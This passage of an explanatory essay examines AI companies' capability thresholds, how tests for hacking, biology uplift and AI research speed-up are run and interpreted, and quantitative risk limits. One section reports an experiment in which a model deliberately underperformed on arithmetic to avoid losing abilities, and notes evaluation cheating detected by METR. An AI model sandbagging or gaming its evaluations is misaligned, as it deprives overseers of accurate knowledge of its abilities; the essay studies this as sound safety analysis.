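Whether OpenAI also obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the obligation began. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had new safeguards in place, so it can argue that the condition for a halt never applied. A stricter reader would say the obligation began on 7 August. OpenAI paused a good deal of Astra work that month and held back its largest training run until the 28th, but it continued smaller-scale work under tighter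 controls.

### Why ability is the usual basis

A developer can test a model's capabilities before anyone gets hurt, which is a major advantage over most other things an assessor could measure. Records of past harm are little use for assessing a kind of attack that has never happened, but a developer can at least test a restricted copy of a model for the skill the attack would need.

A single threshold can cover both misuse and loss of control. A model that can break into well-defended networks is dangerous if a criminal directs it to do so, or if it does so unprompted while carrying out another task. For models that reach its High threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI therefore requires protection against malicious users before outside release, and protection against a misaligned model (one that acts against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company.

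Karnofsky makes a more political argument in the Carnegie Endowment primer. People who disagree bitterly about whether dangerous AI is close can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. Someone who thinks a model will never be able to guide a novice through making a weapon can sign the commitment expecting never to have to act on it, while someone who expects such a model next year gets a plan for it. He adds that companies can try out the rules before regulators adopt them, and that engineers can see from a written list of safeguards what they need to build and by when.

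This is a good argument, but agreeing on a threshold early partly postpones the disagreement. People who accepted the threshold when no model was close to it may later dispute whether a particular model has crossed it, particularly if a delay would cost them money.

### Objections to the thresholds as written

The thresholds in these documents depend heavily on words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "many". Suppose that 50 groups a year attempted a biological attack and 1% of them would succeed without AI. A model that raised the rate to 2% would add one successful attack every two years, while a model that raised it to 20% would add nine or ten a year, and both could count as giving meaningful assistance.

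The wording about safeguards is no more precise. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the blogger ailabwatch judged the 2025 version clearly better than the first but "underspecified". The blogger complained that it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and so thought it wasn't much of a commitment.

OpenAI's published evidence on Astra included working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and strong results on tests of exploit development. It is debatable whether this amounts to exploiting flaws in "many" critical systems. OpenAI concluded that it did, or at least that the evidence as a whole met the standard. The loose wording allowed this cautious reading, but a company in more of a hurry could have concluded from it that the standard was not met.

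Defenders of loosely worded thresholds can argue that some looseness is unavoidable. If a company wrote only "scores above 80% on test T", it would be bound to that number even after discovering that the test was poor or that the answers had leaked into the training data. Courts manage to apply loose phrases such as "reasonable care", but they are independent of the parties. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board. Loose wording would be easier to accept if somebody outside the company had a say in what it meant.

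A related complaint is that the companies don't say what chance of catastrophe they would accept. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, with results from 8% to 35%. Among other gaps, they found that almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified a capability that would make the company pause development.

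In its legal framework, OpenAI defines the harm it covers as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the bar in its Preparedness Framework. It says that it estimates probabilities for most of the risks covered, but it doesn't publish a limit on the probability. Any developer who declares a risk "sufficiently" small has some acceptable level in mind, and outsiders can't challenge that level if they don't know what it is. Any figure for an unprecedented attack would be partly guesswork, and a false number could do more harm than none, which is a reason to give a range.

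Thresholds that each cover one ability can also miss dangerous combinations. Imagine a model that falls just short of High for hacking, but can work unsupervised for weeks and is good at hiding what it does. It might be more dangerous than a better hacker that loses track of its task after an hour. OpenAI has a second list, Research Categories, that includes long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. But the responses listed for those two abilities apply only if the model has reached High or Critical in one of the three main areas, so they would not apply to the model in this example.

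The exploratory loss-of-control tiers in the OpenAI legal framework come closer to a solution. A model reaches the second tier if it can match an expert on complex, sustained tasks and also reliably evade detection. Writing thresholds for combinations of abilities is feasible if developers start with a scenario and list the abilities it requires, but unmanageable if they try to cover every pair. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued more broadly that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they have thought of all the important routes to harm. Few developers could defend that last assumption with much confidence.

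Some harms don't get a threshold at all. Andrew Maynard, who studies risk at Arizona State University, uses the term *orphan risks* for dangers that people overlook because they don't fit the usual ways of measuring and managing risk. OpenAI's five criteria can exclude dangers in this way. Harm that builds up slowly, such as growing dependence on machines for important decisions, tends to fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI placed nuclear weapons among its Research Categories despite their severity, largely because it cannot fully study their development without classified information.

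Persuasion is the most disputed case. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for it, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A model would reach that threshold by producing content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would address the problem through restrictions on political campaigning, rules for how its models behave, and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

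OpenAI reasonably argues that monitoring how people use a model may reveal more about influence campaigns than testing it before release. But the old threshold described a much stronger ability than running an influence campaign. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could also talk its way past the staff who guard it, and thezvi is right that the developer should still track this ability even if society also needs to respond to it. An assessor can't treat a result below every threshold as clearance for harms that the developer has stopped testing for.

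Finally, the companies can rewrite their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. The first change is smaller than it sounds because, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, the old rule scored a model after OpenAI had added safeguards. A very capable model with good enough safeguards could therefore already have counted as medium risk.

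The clause about rivals is a more serious change. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. Even so, the standard now depends partly on how careless OpenAI's competitors are. If two companies both had such a clause, each could cite the other's weaker safeguards as grounds for weakening its own.

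Companies need some power to revise their thresholds, because none could have written thresholds in 2023 that would never need changing. Publishing each version helps, because outsiders can compare them and see what was removed. Shared rules would help more, because companies could no longer use less careful rivals as an excuse to weaken their thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that every developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

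California's SB 53 already restrains revision a little by requiring a large developer that makes a material change to its published framework to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law. The instruction to halt development at Critical is in a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as its own approach and which can go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could probably change that instruction without having to explain why under SB 53.

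## Testing whether a threshold has been crossed

However a company words its thresholds, someone has to decide from test results whether a model has reached one. Most of the evidence comes from question sets, long tasks, simulated environments and trials with people, in rising order of cost. The more expensive tests more closely resemble the event people fear, but testers can't afford to run them as often.

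Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, judges such tests by two standards from the social sciences. A test is *valid* if it measures what the tester wants to know, and *reliable* if it gives consistent results. Question sets are usually reliable, because a tester can put hundreds of questions to a model in an afternoon and repeat them with the next model. Their validity is more doubtful. One model outscored most specialists on the virology questions, but experts wrote those questions in their own technical language, and a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

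### Long tasks

METR measures how long a job a model can finish, counting length by the time a skilled person needs for the same job. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains the procedure. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, then finds the length at which the curve passes through 50%. That length is the model's *time horizon*. One way to write the curve is

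P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's success rate at 50% on tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% on tasks lasting only 27 minutes. These two points give a *k* of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model would finish a 16-hour task about one time in three. An employer who needs dependable work should use the 27-minute figure, but the 16-hour task should worry a security officer because an attacker can keep trying.

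The method needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR ran short of them. The upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of data. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Even so, by May METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it called any measurement above that unreliable with the tasks it had.

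Longer tasks are slow and expensive to create because people have to do them first. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled programmers in another study, paying three people to complete a 40-hour task costs $18,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $540,000, and a model released a few months later might be able to do those too.

METR has begun to compare costs instead. According to The Decoder, METR studied a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, in which people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each one-percent gain. METR then gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each to work on the same problem.

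Automatic scoring raises another validity problem. METR's *Notes* include a study of code that recent AI agents wrote and that passed a standard test. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. That may well be true, but a threshold set at, say, a 100-hour horizon would be of no use until someone had built the tasks to test it.

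### A simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. When each model could process 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three runs out of ten. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

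Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks. Suppose every step succeeds independently with the same probability. A model completes all 32 steps about 3% of the time at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 38% at 97%. A small improvement can therefore make a model that almost always failed succeed often, and a tester who records only completed attacks would see little sign of this beforehand.

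Three successes in ten attempts is also a rough measurement, with a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Repetition would help the attacker less if the attempts aren't independent, and they may not be, because the same obstacle could stop all five.

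A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be capable of it. If it fails all *n* attempts, the highest true success rate *p* that remains plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

| Failures, with no success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance at that rate of a success in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 3% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

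Ten failed runs cannot show that a model is unable to carry out an attack. A hundred runs without a success are much better evidence, because if the runs are independent, they put the model's success rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. But a hundred runs of a long simulation are expensive, and the 3% figure applies only to the tools and instructions the testers used.

### A trial with novices

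The most direct way to test whether a model helps people do something is to give the model to some of them and not to others. The difference in their results is the *uplift*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked individually on five tasks. Three core tasks, which formed a sequence, simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants knew the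 goal of each task but received no protocol, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or raising it more than two and a half times. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

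The separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, against 55% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for each stage of a project would also overstate the gain, since the same model gives a multiplier of only 1.3 for the whole core sequence.

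The participants' conversations with the models help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is good evidence that question sets overstated how much the models of mid-2025 could help a novice, but weak evidence about better models or more practised users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. By the time they published in February 2026, newer models had already surpassed most of those they tested, and any trial that takes months to run and analyse will have the same problem.

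### Why a low score may mislead

Passing a test shows that a model has the ability being tested, unless the answers had leaked or the model cheated. Failing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the tester may not have got it to perform as well as it can. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, for example by improving the instructions, adding tools, allowing more time or training it on a few worked examples.

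Elicitation can determine whether a model is found to have crossed a threshold. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman et al., 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of software flaws. If the threshold were 50%, a tester whose single agent scored 15% would conclude that the model was below it, while another tester using the team method might get about 65% and conclude that the model had crossed it. In AISI's simulation, raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off.

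After release, thousands of people will look for better ways to use a model, for as long as it is available. A company that reports "not crossed" should therefore say how hard its testers tried, what tools they used and whether the scores were still rising when they stopped. If they were, the testers had established only a minimum for the model's ability.

Deliberate underperformance, or *sandbagging*, is harder to deal with. A model does worse than it can because something in its training or the situation favours a low score. In a 2024 experiment, the testing organisation Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document indicating that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The model's accuracy on multiplication fell from 99% to 34%. The situation was artificial, but a tester who saw only the 34% score would have concluded that the model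 was bad at multiplication. A developer could also train a model to fail particular tests.

Repeating a test doesn't solve the problem of a model holding back. A thousand failures put an upper limit on the model's success rate only while it is holding back, and someone might later find a way to make it stop. The problem may also get worse, because recent models are better at distinguishing tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability.

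Testers have some ways to check whether a model's results are misleading. In its 2025 assessment of GPT-5, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The same review detected many cases of cheating, which can raise scores. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions meant to show whether the results were misleading. Testers can also train a model briefly on correct answers, since an ability it already had should return quickly. Each of these checks needs access or information that only the developer can give, so an outsider with an ordinary account cannot safely certify that a model is below a threshold.

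### The verdict "cannot rule out"

Developers have responded to these difficulties with a third verdict, that a model may have crossed the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include measures against the theft of the model's weights. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had reached the biological-weapons threshold, but it had not established that it had. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

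OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, pausing some work on the model weeks before confirming the Critical rating. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI called the August assessment preliminary and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

Acting before there is proof makes sense when unnecessary safeguards cost far less than the damage from missing ones. Let *q* be the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, *c* the cost of unnecessary safeguards, and *D* the expected damage if the model has the ability and nobody has protected against it. The safeguards are worth having whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*D*. If *c* is $20 million and *D* is $2 billion, they are worth having whenever *q* is above 1%. Few of the tests described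 here could bring an honest tester's estimate of *q* that low.

If a company reaches the same verdict for every new model, its threshold no longer separates one model from another, and the only real question is whether the safeguards are good enough. An assessor can check for this by asking the company what result would have led it to conclude that a model had not crossed the threshold.

The verdict on Astra was useful because it led to immediate precautions and a definite answer within a month. The biology verdicts of 2025 are less clear. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, but the results were not enough to clear it, because the interval still allowed for more than a doubling of success and nobody had agreed beforehand how much uplift would be too much. Anthropic was right to apply the protections in the circumstances, though its threshold contributed little to the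 decision.

A better use of the same caution is to set a measurable warning level below the threshold. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed an early-warning level for hacking in spring 2025 before reaching the threshold itself. Google said it had sped up its work on safeguards in response. Newman and colleagues want such margins, and want independent bodies to help set them. Kasirzadeh argues for wider margins at the higher levels, with the developer required to show that a model is safe.

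The margin should be wider when the ability grows faster. If the ability doubled every four months and the safeguards took six months to build, the warning would have to come at about 35% of the dangerous level. A company that tests only every few months would need to set the warning level lower still.

### A close case: the speed of AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The company calls this "dramatic acceleration" and expects serious risks from automated research at that point. Although a numerical threshold looks easier to test, by November 2026 the company's models were close enough to it for informed people to disagree about whether they had crossed it.

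Anthropic had said all year that the threshold had not yet been crossed. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a small staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling and estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

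By then METR was already making its own assessment, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main result, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if progress were really 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

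The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. An assessor who sees only public products will tend to notice an acceleration late.

METR measured how quickly the models improved, not how much of the improvement AI caused. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and its rough guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On that guess, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), compared with 1.9 overall. Other causes are possible. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up since 2023 on three of four public measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. A new training method of that kind can raise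 the pace whether or not AI helped to invent it.

The index could overstate or understate progress. METR warned that it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rise look steeper. It can also miss real gains, though. In August, Anthropic said an internal model was noticeably better for the company's own work than its predecessor, Mythos 5, but the model scored only 1.5 points higher on the index, which thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated was about a month's progress.

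The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports far higher numbers from Anthropic's staff. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if each answer were accurate, research would speed up by much less than 12 times, because part of the work doesn't go any faster. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a more detailed model and estimates that staff who worked four times as fast would produce progress about 1.75 times as fast.

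A randomised trial would be the obvious test, but researchers may no longer be able to run one. METR (2026) tried to repeat an earlier trial with software developers and found the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. The developers who refused may well be those AI helps most, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit.

Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion properly either. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but a government agency could read the evidence in private.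 METR did see enough to say that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Based on her own reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. She may be right, but an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 does not establish it, and it certainly doesn't support a confident "no". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish promises Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

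"Cannot rule out" is the right verdict here, and it should have the same consequences as it did for biology and hacking. No foreseeable measurement will distinguish a speed-up of 1.9 from one of 2. If Anthropic waited another year for data to show that the doubling was sustained, it would spend that year doing research at the faster pace, with only the safeguards it had judged sufficient for a slower one.

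## Estimating the risk directly

A *risk threshold* directly limits the probability of a given amount of harm. A capability threshold is less direct, because knowing that a model has crossed it, or that nobody can rule this out, doesn't tell us how much danger the model adds. For example, Anthropic could be certain that AI has doubled the speed of its research and still not know whether this makes a catastrophe slightly or much more likely.

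*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of the form such a limit could take: the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. A company would have to choose its limit in advance, for the same reason it should set a test's pass mark before seeing the results.

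They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because society cares about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. Measuring risks in a common unit also makes them comparable. A company that sets its hacking and biology thresholds separately could be tolerating ten expected deaths a year from one and a thousand from the other without noticing. And a limit on risk leaves the company free to find the cheapest protection that works.

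The main difficulty is producing the estimate. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and with what resources. A company that has to stay under a risk limit also has a motive to underestimate the risk.

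### A worked estimate

The simplest formula is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that groups make 20 attempts a year to start a deadly outbreak, that 0.1% of attempts succeed without AI, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 20 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 200 a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 0.3%, expected deaths rise to 600, so the model adds 400. Suppose also that a regulator limits added deaths to 100 a year. The table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten.

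| Case | Expected deaths without AI | With the model | Added | Within the limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 200 | 600 | 400 | No |
| 2 attempts a year | 20 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| Success rises by a tenth as much, to 0.12% | 200 | 240 | 40 | Yes |
| 1,000 deaths per success | 20 | 60 | 40 | Yes |
| 200 attempts a year | 2,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | No |

A tenfold error in any one input can reverse the conclusion, and nobody knows the number of would-be attackers to within a factor of ten. If two inputs could each be ten times too high or too low, the model could be adding anywhere from 4 to 40,000 deaths a year.

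Waiting to see whether attacks succeed wouldn't narrow the range much. The model raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from 2% to about 6%. The chance of ten years without a successful attack is then about 55% with the model and about 82% without it, so a developer who cited such a decade would have only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What nuclear power and aviation do

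Other industries do set limits of this kind. Koessler and her colleagues collected several:

- In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could then expect one every 20 years.
- In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual British rule is that an operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.
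- The Dutch nuclear limit becomes much stricter as accidents get larger. It allows an accident that kills 10 people a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, one that kills 100 a probability of 1 in 10 million, and one that kills 1,000 a probability of 1 in a billion.

The Dutch rule corrects a weakness of expected harm, which treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one each. Most people would judge the single accident worse, especially if it might overwhelm hospitals or set off further failures. A limit for AI should probably also give extra weight to large accidents, since the main concern is harm so large that recovery is difficult.

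Borrowing the numbers themselves would be harder. If we extend the Dutch rule to 10,000 deaths, it allows a probability of 1 in 100 billion a year. In the invented example, the chance of such an attack was already about 2% before the model existed, so no AI developer could have kept the total probability within that limit. Established limits also differ by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

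Most regulators appear to have copied their figures from other industries instead of working them out. Shipping regulators are an exception, although they took from aviation a figure for how much benefit to society must accompany the risk of one death, measuring benefit by company revenue. If AI led to a new class of antibiotics, for example, revenue would miss much of the benefit, and it is doubtful that any existing industry offers a good comparison.

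Aviation engineers can use a figure like one in a billion because they have failure rates for the parts. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The risk of attacks on computer networks is harder to calculate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that organisations often keep breaches private, that damage spreads between connected systems, and that attackers change their methods when defences improve, so a model built on old data soon goes out of date.

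Anyone setting a limit must also decide which dangers and what period it covers. The US regulator of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), but later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI regulator allowed 100 added deaths for each of nine kinds of attack, it would allow 900 in total. A limit on harm within 12 months would suit company budgets but might exclude a biological weapon that takes three years to develop.

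### Working back to a capability threshold

Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. A company would first set a limit on risk, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and finally find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. It would rely on that threshold for day-to-day decisions. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to judge whether plants need new requirements.

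In the invented example, the limit of 100 added deaths allows the success rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.15%. So the capability threshold should be set at the level of help that would make attackers 50% more likely to succeed. By the same arithmetic, a model that would add 400 deaths without safeguards needs safeguards that prevent at least three-quarters of them. Developers rarely publish such a figure, which is a good reason to try the calculation even with rough numbers.

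No trial could directly confirm that a model had reached such a threshold. Researchers would need nearly 80,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%, but the largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants in total.

Koessler and her colleagues want companies to consider the estimates when making decisions, but not to be bound by them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or commission further tests, rather than stop automatically. It could also keep a capability threshold that looked too high given the estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them or if the ability had large benefits. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it also lets a company discard any estimate it dislikes. Requiring the company to publish the estimate and its reason for setting it aside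 would make that harder.

Some developers use an *outcome-based threshold*, which falls between the two kinds of threshold. They start from a catastrophe and judge whether the model would make it possible, without putting a number on the probability. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, is the clearest example. Meta named outcomes such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill, described scenarios that could lead to them, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model gave significant help but did not enable the scenario, Meta would not release it. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold starts from an ability but also refers to an outcome, expected harm on a severe scale.

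Starting from the outcome is useful because testers must think through the whole path to harm, including obstacles that have nothing to do with the model. But a model that "enables" a scenario might raise the chance of catastrophe by one in ten or one in ten million, and Meta's wording doesn't distinguish between them. The word "uniquely" is also a problem, because a model no longer uniquely enables an attack once a rival has released an equally capable one.

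### An attempt to put numbers on hacking

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the risk comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the best-resourced states. They used a longer version of the formula above:

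expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divided each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines, and multiplied together the chances of completing each step, given success at the previous one. They then estimated every quantity separately for attackers with little or no AI, with the best AI of autumn 2025, and with AI that could solve every task in two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

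To link test scores to real attacks, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached to consider one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For a model able to solve a given test task, each expert estimated quantities such as how many criminals would attack and how often they would succeed. For each quantity, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated again. With ten quantities and five levels of difficulty for each, one scenario could require 50 such judgements from every expert.

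That was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios, so the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges thousands of times, multiplying them together each time, to produce a range for the total damage in each scenario.

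The AI of 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. Expected damage was higher still if attackers had AI that could solve all the test tasks. The main reason for the increase varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging.

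In the other two scenarios, espionage by top-tier states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts explained that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, which is possible. But part of the reduction probably came from the method. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers calculated the average from the lowest value *a*, the best guess *m* and the highest value *b*:

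average = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

Suppose the original range is 1 to 21, with a best guess of 2 and an average of 5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 1 to 3, the average falls to 2, although nobody has given a reason to expect fewer attacks. Murray and colleagues noticed that the language model did tend to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the originals.

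The human experts and the simulated ones often disagreed. In the ransomware scenario, their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. For total risk, the human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The humans also disagreed among themselves, more so on the harder tasks. One gave a figure that was one third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

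A tenfold disagreement is enough to reverse the conclusion of the worked example, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The disagreement also supports the worry about low estimates, because a developer free to choose between human and simulated experts could pick whichever group's estimate kept its model under the limit, and say that either choice followed a published method.

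The exercise is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. If two experts differ because one expects AI to attract many new criminals and the other doesn't, researchers can look for evidence on that point. The estimates for "current" AI are also out of date. They were based on a model that solved 55% of Cybench's tasks, and the leading models of late 2026 are much better at hacking. The estimates for AI that solves every task are probably more relevant now.

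### Compared with what?

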